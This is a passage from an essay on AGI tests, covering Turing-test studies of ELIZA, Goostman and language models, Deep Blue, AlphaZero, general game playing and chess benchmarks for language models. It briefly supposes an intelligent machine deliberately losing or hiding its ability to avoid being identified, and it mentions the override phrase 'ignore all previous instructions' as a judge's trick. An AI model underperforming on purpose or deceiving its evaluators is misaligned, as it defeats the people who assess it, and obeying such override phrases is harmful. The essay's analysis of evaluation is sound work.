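Shieber's argument uses the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a questioner becomes almost certain of a claim by asking random questions that a cheat could not have prepared for. If a machine answers from a table that covers half of all possible conversations, and the judge picks conversations at random, the machine has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten of them. Passing still doesn't logically prove that the machine is intelligent, but Shieber argued that the remaining doubt is too small to matter in practice.

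Storage limits are a good answer to Block's machine, but they don't rule out other unintelligent methods, such as a chatbot with a few hundred lines of code, which needs very little storage. Inferring intelligence from a pass also requires assuming that the judge's questions ranged widely enough to defeat simple tricks, and that any compact method that can handle such questions counts as intelligent. The second assumption is plausible, but someone who shares Block's view of intelligence may dispute it.

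### Questions that only a human could answer

Turing conceded that a machine might think differently from a person. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Robert French made a more detailed version of this point. He argued that the test could detect only *human* intelligence, because an interrogator could ask questions whose answers depend on having lived a human life.

French's interrogator first asks ordinary people to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. Few people have considered these questions before, but they tend to agree that both names are bad, because the sounds call up associations that English speakers have absorbed over many years. A machine without that history would give noticeably different ratings, however intelligent it was.

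French compared the Turing test to one devised by islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They decide that something can fly only if they can't tell it apart from a seagull on radar. Helicopters and bats fail this test, although both can fly.

Block argues that an intelligent machine might also fail because it believed that acting intelligently was against its interests. An AGI that never lied would fail if the interrogator asked, "Are you a computer?" These arguments strongly support Turing's view that the test isn't necessary. They apply under nearly every definition of AGI, since few definitions require a machine to pass for a human.

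French's prediction about which questions would expose a machine looks less certain now. A language model hasn't had a human childhood, but it has trained on a huge amount of text by people who have, and it may have learned many of their associations.

### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitates a psychotherapist. As Block describes it, the program looks for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA might ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. It swaps "you" and "me" to turn a statement into a question. It also stores some earlier sentences, so that it can return to a previous topic, such as the patient's boyfriend, when the latest remark contains no keyword. When none of these methods works, it uses a stock reply such as "Who is the psychiatrist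 here, you or me?"

Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to his program ELIZA in private, but she was not trying to find out whether it was human. Block adds that ELIZA rarely fooled anyone for long if they set out to explore what it could do. So ELIZA shows that people can talk happily to a program with no understanding, which is a problem for the Turing test only if the judges also fail to probe the program.

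The Loebner Prize competition ran regular versions of the test from 1991 to 2019. The early contests limited each conversation to one topic, which made prepared replies far more useful. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers later made the grand prize harder to win by requiring a robot body as well as conversation, partly because chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any sign of being able to think. Before any program had passed the original test, the organizers had in effect decided that it wasn't sufficient.

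In 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33 percent of the judges that it was human. The organizers counted fooling 30 percent of judges as a pass. They based this threshold on Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

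Temtsin and colleagues follow Copeland in arguing that this passage is a forecast of how far computers would have come by about 2000, not a rule for scoring the game. The rule was the comparison with the man and the woman. A later remark of Turing's fits this reading. In 1952 he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed his test, so he can hardly have thought that fulfilling his forecast for 2000 would count as passing.

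Goostman's designers also gave it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute odd or ignorant answers to his age or to English being his second language. Goostman's result is therefore evidence that five minutes of chat with a forgiving judge is not a sufficient test, but we can learn little from it about the much harder test that Turing described.

### Language models take the test

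In the first results, language models did not always beat ELIZA at the game, even though they can discuss almost any subject. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online test in which each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. With the best prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for real people, 22 percent for ELIZA and 20 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 can write essays and simple programs, which ELIZA can't, so the test was not ranking systems by their general ability.

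Temtsin and colleagues thought researchers had followed Turing's instructions too loosely. They ran 37 games in which an interrogator talked to a person and GPT-4-Turbo at the same time, and another 37 with a man and a woman as the benchmark. There was no time limit. GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of Turing's standard, because interrogators identified the computer in 36 of its 37 games (97 percent) but identified the man in only 43 percent of the others, which is no better than guessing.

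The games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of all 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit discourages judges from probing further, but longer games in their data didn't produce significantly better judgments.

GPT-4-Turbo was tested with only one prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the failure was due to the model and how much to the instructions. The prompt told it to use formal language, answer in at most two sentences and seldom ask a question back, which isn't how most students chat.

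Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested models with and without detailed instructions. The study used 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform. Participants took turns as judges and human witnesses. Each judge had a split screen, with a human on one side and a machine on the other, and up to five minutes to decide which was which. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games.

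In the basic prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it recent news and the instructions that the human witnesses had received. The "persona" prompt added an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. They included ELIZA to check that the judges could spot a weak opponent.

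They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new online participants and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online group, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Online group, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
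| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Inattention probably doesn't explain the 50 percent score, because the same judges recognized the human in 77 percent of five-minute games against ELIZA. They could tell people from machines when the difference was large enough. Tripling the time didn't help them tell the language models from people, although judges and witnesses exchanged nearly three times as many messages.

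GPT-4.5's score of 73 percent is odd, because a model that judges couldn't distinguish from a human should have scored about 50 percent. A judge who knew about this result could have identified the human fairly often by always picking the witness who seemed less human. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness matches the judge's idea of a human, and the persona matched that idea better than most of the actual humans did. They suggest that the humans might have scored as well as the model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

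These models were not Block's machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, enough to store about 13 billion replies of 60 characters. The median five-minute conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge. By the estimate above, a complete table for a conversation of that length would need about 10⁷² entries. Shieber's argument therefore applies to these passes, and the models must have produced most of their replies by some more general method.

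### What the judges were testing

That general method need not be general intelligence. The persona prompt gave GPT-4.5 instructions on how to behave in a chat. It didn't make the model better at mathematics, chess or running a business, yet the model's success rate rose from 36 to 73 percent. If the same model can fail or pass depending on whether someone tells it to use slang, the result can't be a good measure of its general ability.

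Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without any would fail trivially, by identifying itself as an AI. They also argue that superficial tricks can make a model fail but aren't enough to make it pass, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. The ELIZA results partly support this. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude, but judges still picked it only 23 percent of the time.

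So the persona prompt probably brought out an ability GPT-4.5 already had, and in that sense its poor result with the basic prompt was a false failure. But the ability was imitating a person in conversation. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

The judges' questions support the same conclusion. In 61 percent of games, judges made small talk, such as asking about the witness's job or day. In half, they asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their decisions, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing, such as a typo, or how the conversation had flowed. Judges were among the most accurate when they chose a witness as the human because that witness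 didn't know something.

Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. That counts somewhat against French's prediction, though none of these judges had ratings from a human survey. The most effective strategies were typing nonsense and telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for getting a language model to abandon its prompt. Few judges tried either, and those who did may simply have been better judges.

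Someone who thinks that Turing's test is sufficient can fairly object that most of these judges made little use of the questioning it allows. Turing expected questions about sonnets, arithmetic and chess, with follow-up questions to check whether the witness understood its own answers. How much a pass shows depends on the questions, so a witness that passes after a chat about the weather hasn't shown that it can do much else.

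Accepting the objection preserves Turing's claim but means giving up the five-minute test as a way to detect AGI. Under a definition that requires every human task, or the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, a model like LLaMa-3.1-405B is not an AGI, so its pass is a false positive. Once many such models can pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls toward one, as it did for chess when engines became common. A failure is also weak evidence, since the model may only have lacked a well-written persona.

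Jones and Bergen suggest harder versions that last for hours, use experts as judges, pay judges for being right or let them practice with feedback. With hours to spend, a judge could teach both witnesses an invented game and watch them play it, or give them real work to do, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng has proposed in a variant of the test. Using slang would no longer be enough for a witness to pass, but an AGI that was too good at the game would still have to lose sometimes to avoid being identified as a machine.

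## Chess and Go programs that beat the champions

People still argue about whether any machine has met Turing's own standard, but one clearly passed the chess test in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Hardly anyone concluded that Deep Blue was an AGI, even though some leading researchers had expected for decades that a machine would need something like human thought to play that well.

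### What people expected of a chess champion

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) admitted that a chess program might have no practical importance. He chose chess because its rules and goal are sharply defined and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. He noted that people generally thought skillful chess required "thinking", so a machine that played well would force them "either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow what they meant by the word.

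Shannon also pointed out a bad argument in Edgar Allan Poe's 1830s essay about a touring chess "automaton". Poe reasoned that a real machine would always win, and since this one sometimes lost, a person must be operating it. A chess master was indeed hidden inside, but the argument was still poor because a machine can play chess and lose.

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were building a chess program, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted a year earlier that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade.

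The arithmetic made this view reasonable. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly 1,000 positions, and there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of 40 moves. A machine that examined one game every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Storing the right reply to every position would take about 10⁴³ entries, which, as with Block's table of conversations, is far too many to store. A machine seemed to need to pick out the few moves worth considering, as strong players do.

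Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, speculating that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program that could do so would be generally intelligent, and as temperamental as a person. If someone asked it for a game, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

This makes beating everyone at chess a sufficient test of general intelligence, but not a necessary one, at least if refusing to play counts as a failure. Hofstadter's imaginary program would still be generally intelligent on a day when it scored zero because it preferred to talk about poetry.

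He gave up the claim in February 1996, more than a year before Kasparov lost a match to the machine. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. By then he thought a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings.

John McCarthy liked to repeat a remark by the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod that chess is the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity. Fruit flies are useful because a generation takes about a week and 1,000 of them fit in a bottle. McCarthy's note *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence* (1982) says chess is similarly convenient to study because programs are easy to compare with human players and many positions have a known best move. He also wrote that chess "involves only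 some of the intellectual mechanisms required for general intelligence", and counted this as an advantage because it let researchers study those mechanisms separately. On McCarthy's view, a champion program might lack most of what general intelligence needs.

### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue followed a plan that Shannon set out in 1950, in which the program uses a formula to score each position. Shannon's rough example counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for badly placed pawns and for the number of moves available.

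Such a formula is misleading in the middle of an exchange. Just after White captures a queen, White appears to be a queen ahead, even if Black is about to capture one in return. The program therefore looks ahead and scores only the positions at the end of each line of play. It then works backward, assuming that White will choose the highest score and Black the lowest. If the program looks one move ahead for each side, White picks the move i that gives

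max over i of [min over j of f(Pᵢⱼ)],

where Pᵢⱼ is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j, and f is the scoring formula.

If each position has 30 legal moves, looking n turns ahead means scoring 30ⁿ positions. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁰ in three minutes, which would be enough to look about 7 turns ahead.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning can nearly double this depth. If the program finds that its opponent can answer a knight move by winning the program's queen, it can reject the knight move without checking whether another reply is even worse. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions to about 2 × 30ⁿᐟ², few enough to search about 14 turns ahead. In practice, Deep Blue looked around 12 turns ahead in a three-minute search, and much further along forcing lines such as a series of checks.

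IBM's Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, but an improved version won the 1997 match 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Most of its speed came from 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. Its scoring formula used about 8,000 features of a position, and its builders set most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters. The program also had a library of opening moves.

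Deep Blue couldn't have played even checkers. Its chips generated chess moves, and its formula scored positions on features such as pawns and king safety. Programmers could use the same general method of searching and scoring for other games, but they had to write a new scoring formula for each one. The method worked badly in Go, where players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, because a position can have up to 361 legal moves and nobody knew how to write a good formula for judging who was ahead.

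In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis listed questions about chess that Deep Blue couldn't answer, such as what checkmate was and whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". Davis was writing after the 1996 match, which he thought Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. He added that this kind of abstraction would matter even if a later program won, as one did the following year.

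McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997), a review published a month after that year's match, complained that competition had made chess programs less useful to science. If geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing, McCarthy wrote, they would have learned something, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." Early chess programs considered only the more promising moves, as people do, but sometimes threw out good ones. Around 1969, programmers found that their programs won more games by examining every move. They also dropped a technique from an early Soviet program, which could recognize that a move resembled one that had already failed in a similar position.

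McCarthy also imagined a chessboard 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He expected people to play on it almost as well as usual, because they would divide the board into regions and think about each in turn. Programs like Deep Blue treated the position as a whole, so he expected them to be unable to search deeply. If the wider board meant four times as many legal moves, the best-case depth calculated above would fall from about 14 turns to 10, which is a serious handicap but perhaps a smaller one than McCarthy had in mind.

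### What AlphaGo and AlphaZero could learn

In 1996, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the next "arbitrary measure" would be now that machines were so good at chess, and suggested Go. McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) still described Go programs as "very bad players". In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

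AlphaGo's builders trained neural networks to judge who was ahead, instead of writing a formula for it. The networks learned first from records of human games and then from games the program played against itself. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

For any position, AlphaZero's network gives a probability for each possible move and estimates the likely result of the game. A search uses both to look ahead, spending most of its time on promising moves. At first, the network's outputs are random, so the program makes senseless moves against itself, but each game still ends in a win, a loss or a draw. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those produced by the search and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The improved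 network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better games for further training.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, given only the rules and starting from random play, reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours and the shogi program Elmo after two, according to Google DeepMind (2018). It examined tens of thousands of chess positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue, because its neural network directed the search to better moves.

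The word "general" in that title describes the learning algorithm, which could produce a champion-level player in any of the three games. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess or shogi can't play Go well.

AlphaZero's method is much more general than Deep Blue's. To have it play checkers, DeepMind would have needed to supply the rules, choose a way to represent the board and moves as numbers, and run the training again, but nobody would have needed to work out what makes a checkers position good. However, all three of AlphaZero's games are two-player games with no hidden information and no element of chance. The results didn't show that the method would work in games where players hold secret cards, let alone in tasks where nobody can write down the rules or say who won.

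The four hours are also misleading about how quickly AlphaZero learned. Thousands of specialized processors played games in parallel, and the full chess training took about 44 million games. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000, so AlphaZero played about as many games as 200 such people. Its wins are therefore weak evidence of general intelligence by ARC Prize's standard, which is learning as efficiently as a human.

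DeepMind's next system, MuZero, removed one of these limits. AlphaZero used the rules to work out what position each move would lead to, whereas MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). This let it play Atari video games from the images on the screen, and it also matched earlier superhuman results in chess, Go and shogi. But like AlphaZero, it had to train separately for each game.

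Even within one game, beating the best players doesn't guarantee skill in every position. KataGo, a Go program that learned mostly by playing itself, is stronger than any human. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, beat it in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a threat it failed to detect. Another program had found the weakness by playing KataGo repeatedly. Professional players would have seen the danger, but their ordinary games against such programs hadn't exposed this weakness.

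### Handing programs the rules of unseen games

One way to fix the chess test is to choose the game after the builders have finished the program. They then can't write a scoring formula for that game or have the program practice it 44 million times. In the International General Game Playing Competition, which began in 2005, programs had to play games that their builders had never seen. *Regular Games* (2025) describes general game playing as a version of AGI limited to games, based on the belief that an intelligent agent should be able to adapt to any game it is given.

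Each program received the rules as text in a formal language, often only 30 to 120 seconds before play, and usually had 5 to 30 seconds for each move, according to *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019). This language, the Game Description Language, can express any finite, turn-based game without chance or hidden information, for any number of players. *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (2020) explains that each game description has to define everything from scratch, even a board or the addition of two numbers. A description of chess in this language includes how a queen moves, but not that losing it is usually very damaging.

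The winners used several methods, which *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) reviews. ClunePlayer, the 2005 winner, turned the rules into a simplified model of the game. It looked for features that helped estimate the expected payoff, how much control each player had and how soon the game would end.

CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007, 2008 and 2012, used random simulations instead. To compare two moves, it played many quick games to the end after each one, mostly at random, and chose the move that led to better results. If one move wins 60 percent of these games and another wins 40 percent, the first is probably better. The method doesn't require an explanation of why a move is better, so it works for almost any game with clear rules and a definite end. A later program, WoodStock, treated the rules as a set of constraints, a little like the rules of a sudoku.

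| System | What people supplied for each game | What one finished player could play |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | The rules, a scoring formula, opening moves and special chips | Chess |
| AlphaZero | The rules and a way to represent the board and moves | The one game it had trained on |
| MuZero | Legal moves and results during play, but no rules for looking ahead | The one game it had trained on |
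| CadiaPlayer | The rules, shortly before play | Any game the language could describe |

CadiaPlayer was in one sense the most general player in the table, although it played chess much worse than Deep Blue. It was plainly not an AGI, since it couldn't hold a conversation or learn a game from a friend's explanation, and winning the competition only meant beating other programs. So it is a counterexample to the idea that only an AGI could win at games its builders had never seen.

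CadiaPlayer passed the test because its builders knew the language that would be used to describe the games, even though they didn't know which games would come up. They could therefore write a program to handle anything the language could describe. The rules also let the program simulate any move perfectly, which random play depends on. Someone deciding whether to change careers can't run 10,000 quick simulations of the next 20 years. The test proposed on LessWrong, in which an examiner can choose any new environment, would be much harder to prepare for.

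The competition wasn't a fair necessary test either. Most people would play badly if they had 30 seconds to read pages of logical clauses, even if they could learn the same game in ten minutes from a friend with a board. The belief behind the competition is more plausible as a claim about necessity, provided that players get an explanation they can understand and time to practice.

### Are critics moving the goalposts?

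Many AI researchers complain that people count a task as a sign of intelligence only until a machine can do it, a pattern called the AI effect. *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which also contains the chess prediction, includes a well-known slogan for it: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Hofstadter credited the slogan to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

Reactions to Deep Blue seem to fit a pattern in which critics stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence just as a machine becomes good at it. In 1996, the philosopher John Searle said that building a machine to beat us at chess was no more important than building a pocket calculator that adds better than we do. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* said that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot.

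A single narrow machine that passes a test is enough to refute the claim that passing it is sufficient for general intelligence, so people were right to drop that claim about chess once Deep Blue had won. Similarly, someone who believes that only spiders spin webs, and then sees caterpillars spinning one in a tree, should conclude that other animals spin webs too, which doesn't change the meaning of "spider".

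Shannon's two options were to admit that machines can think or to narrow the concept of thinking. People can also keep the concept as it was and conclude that chess doesn't require thinking, as Hofstadter did in 1996. Simon took Shannon's first option and said that he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking", though he admitted that he hadn't expected brute force to make a machine as good as the best humans.

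Winning at chess also became weaker evidence of intelligence as chess engines spread, even though the meaning of intelligence had not changed. In 2018, Kasparov wrote in Science that a smartphone chess app may be stronger than Deep Blue.

The charge of moving the goalposts does hold against one common argument about Deep Blue, that it had no intelligence at all because it searched through millions of moves "blindly". In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) agreed that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. He thought the argument about blind search was a mistake, because any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that aren't intelligent themselves, just as the brain's individual neurons aren't intelligent.

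McDermott asks readers to suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the current position with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The grandmaster isn't aware of the comparison, and the right position "just occurs" to them, so people call it insight. If a computer did the same thing, anyone could watch it work through the list, and the insight would seem to disappear. Someone who withdraws credit whenever they can see how a result came about will never give a machine credit, and would also have to stop calling people intelligent once neuroscientists understood the brain.

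McDermott also compares Deep Blue to an aircraft, but draws the opposite conclusion to Hofstadter's. In McDermott's view, denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess makes as little sense as denying that airplanes fly on the grounds that their wings stay still. The two disagree about whether thinking is more like flying, which birds and aircraft both do, or like flapping, which is one way to fly. Deep Blue would not be an AGI in either case, because it can only play chess.

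Critics also deserve the charge if they change their definition of AGI after a machine has met it. The easiest way to tell is to check what they said beforehand. McCarthy wrote in 1982 that chess involves only part of general intelligence, so he wasn't making excuses when Deep Blue won in 1997. Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program could never be enough for understanding, and whether or not he was right, he didn't change his standard because of Deep Blue. Donkers has also protected himself from the charge by stating in advance what saturating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove.

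Hofstadter's case is less clear. He openly gave up his claim about chess before the decisive match, but he replaced it with the claim that music and literature require a soul. Nobody can check a machine for a soul, so a machine that wrote a great novel could leave him with the same choice again. He did say it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level, which suggests that he wouldn't have dismissed it. He later made a different complaint in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he said, objecting that we learn nothing from it about how people play.

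A critic who has named several sufficient tests and seen a narrow program pass each one should have less confidence in the next test they name. They can still fairly say that none of those programs was an AGI if a different program passed each test, but not if one system passed them all. Deep Blue, AlphaZero and CadiaPlayer could only play games, but a language model that plays chess can also write essays and computer programs, so a critic can't dismiss it as just a chess machine.

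## Language models at the chessboard

Language models can do much more than play games, but they have often played chess badly, so people treat chess as a necessary test of general intelligence and argue that the models fail it. How well a language model plays depends heavily on which model it is and what the tester shows it.

### Results from 2022 to 2026

Most of the results are Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength from the results of games. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player should score on average

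E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76 percent, and a lead of 400 predicts 91 percent. Ratings from different pools of players aren't directly comparable. Those on Lichess, a free chess website, tend to be higher than official tournament ratings.

ChatGPT's early games were full of elementary blunders and illegal moves, as The Spectator recalls. Then, in September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model trained to follow instructions but not to chat, and it played surprisingly well. According to *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023), machine learning models had until then been good at chess only if they were designed for games and given information about the board and pieces. People got moves from the new model by entering the record of a game so far, such as "1. e4 e5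 2. Nf3", and letting it continue the text. Estimates of its rating range from about 1600 to 1800, roughly ordinary club level.

The chat models of the time did far worse. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at most other things, but in games where repeating an illegal move meant losing, it rated below a program that picks legal moves at random. OpenAI researchers mentioned later in 2023 that GPT-4's training data had included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so a lack of examples doesn't explain its poor play. More likely, its chat training or the way people asked for moves hid some of what the model had learned.

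In June 2025, the engineer Robert Caruso had ChatGPT play *Video Chess*, a 1979 program for the Atari 2600 console, on its beginner level. ChatGPT lost after mixing up rooks and bishops and repeatedly losing track of the pieces. Microsoft's Copilot soon lost a similar game. Some people replied that nobody should expect a chatbot to remember a board over many turns, but that a good one will suggest legal and fairly competent moves if given the current position each time.

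Two months later, Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, held a chess tournament for eight language models. It was a knockout with matches of up to four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. Four games are little evidence of which model is better, so the organizers also ran a ranking in which every model played every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* had promised more than a hundred matches for each pair, but Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quotes the organizers as saying "40+". The models received only text and had no tools or software to check their moves. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament and had an estimated human rating of 1686, ahead of xAI's Grok 4 at 1395. Kelly's (2026) *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking by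 February 2026.

The models looked weaker in other tests. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues ran more than 800 games with 13 models, and none of the models beat Maia-1100, a neural network that imitates human players rated about 1100. *LLM Chess* (2025) ranked over 50 models by their games against an opponent that moved at random. In the 2024 trials that led to this benchmark, models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves, but they won no games against the random player.

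The best models of 2026 are much stronger. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), each model played 32 games against chess engines of known strength and was shown the current position before every move. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 on the Lichess scale, and GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071. Newer models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra, play at roughly the same level when shown the position, though few have played enough games for a precise rating.

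For comparison, *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* was written by a player whose Lichess rating is 2100, which is above the 90th percentile on the site. So these models pass if the test is to play chess as well as most people who play it, but they still fail if an AGI has to match the best humans at everything. The formula predicts that Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 5 percent against the median grandmaster, who is rated 2730 on Lichess.

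### Does an illegal move show that there is no board?

The results are much bleaker on ChessBench, a benchmark by the machine learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield. In July 2026 its highest-rated model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1149. An essay on the results, *ChessBench* (2026), argues that the ratings reflect a worse problem, which is that the models lack an adequate internal model of the board.

The essay argues that language models don't reliably know where the pieces are, because they still make illegal moves after training on more chess than anyone could study in several lifetimes. Anyone who knows where the pieces are and how they move, it says, will practically never make an illegal move. It attributes this failure to the models' design rather than a lack of data, and says the failure comes close to showing "next-token pattern-matching without a world model".

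Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the essay *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, which jonathan (2026) published on a York University website. According to jonathan, Claude disputed the claim at first and accepted it only after repeated pushback. Agreement reached this way is weak independent evidence, so the argument has to rest on the numbers.

ChessBench measures "coherence", which is the fraction of moves that are legal multiplied by the fraction of games without any illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.810. Suppose that a game takes 40 moves and that each has the same small chance q of being illegal. Then

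coherence = (1 − q) × (1 − q)⁴⁰ = (1 − q)⁴¹.

For GPT-5.4, q is about 0.2 percent, or one illegal move in roughly 460. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is about one in 195. There are 4,032 ways to name a starting square and a different destination, but only about 30 of them are legal in a typical position, so a system with no information about the board couldn't choose a legal move 459 times out of 460. Both error rates are worse than a competent person's, but they fit a model that usually gets the board right and sometimes makes mistakes, rather than one with no representation of the board.

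The essay also doesn't say whether the models were given the position on each turn. If they were, an illegal move was a failure to work out which moves a piece could legally make, not a failure to remember the board.

Illegal moves alone also don't explain the ratings, contrary to the essay's claim. GPT-5.4 made the fewest illegal moves by this measure, but its rating of 1029 was 120 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so something besides legality must make Gemini stronger.

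In the essay's "decisive test", Claude Opus made legal moves 8 percent of the time unaided and 73 percent of the time when given a list of the legal moves. Choosing from a list doesn't require knowing the position, so the 27 percent of failures with the list must have some other cause, perhaps trouble following instructions or formatting the answer. The same problem could account for part of the 92 percent failure rate without the list. In other tests, recent Claude Opus models that can see the board make a legal move at the first attempt about nine times in ten. By the essay's own account, the result doesn't show whether the model lacks a lasting picture of the board or only has trouble working out which moves are legal.

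People rarely make illegal moves when they can see the board, and chess websites don't let them. A model that sees only a list of moves is more fairly compared with people playing blindfold chess, who hear the moves and have to remember the position. Most casual players would soon lose track of the position, even though they understand how the pieces move.

### What changes when the model can see the board

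If language models played chess badly only because they forget the board, they would play well at first and then badly, and showing them the position would fix the problem. Some games do fit this pattern. In *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, OpenAI's o4-mini played almost perfectly for 15 moves and had the better position against the author, then started to hallucinate. *A Harness for LLM Chess* attributes poor play mostly to poor prompting and presents software that gives models a memory and enforces legal moves. The games improve, but part of the improvement comes from the software, which prevents models from losing through illegal moves.

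Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1149 on ChessBench and 2201 in the games run by Bhaskar and colleagues, a gap of more than 1,000 points. The comparison isn't controlled, because the prompts, opponents and rating scales all differed. But differences between scales are usually a few hundred points at most, so a good part of the gap probably comes from how the tests were run. Taking the lower rating to show that Gemini couldn't play chess would therefore be close to a false failure. In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) criticize existing chess tests of language models as "ad hoc and narrow in scope", and a gap this large supports their criticism.

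Seeing the board didn't help every model. The models of 2024 could request the board and the legal moves but still couldn't beat random play. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) removes the need for memory by giving the model a single position, written as a line of text that lists the pieces row by row. The model has to find the best move. In December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40 of the 100 puzzles. Five human players, most of them strong, solved between 40 and 75 percent of a slightly harder sample. The models therefore lacked some chess ability that doesn't depend on memory.

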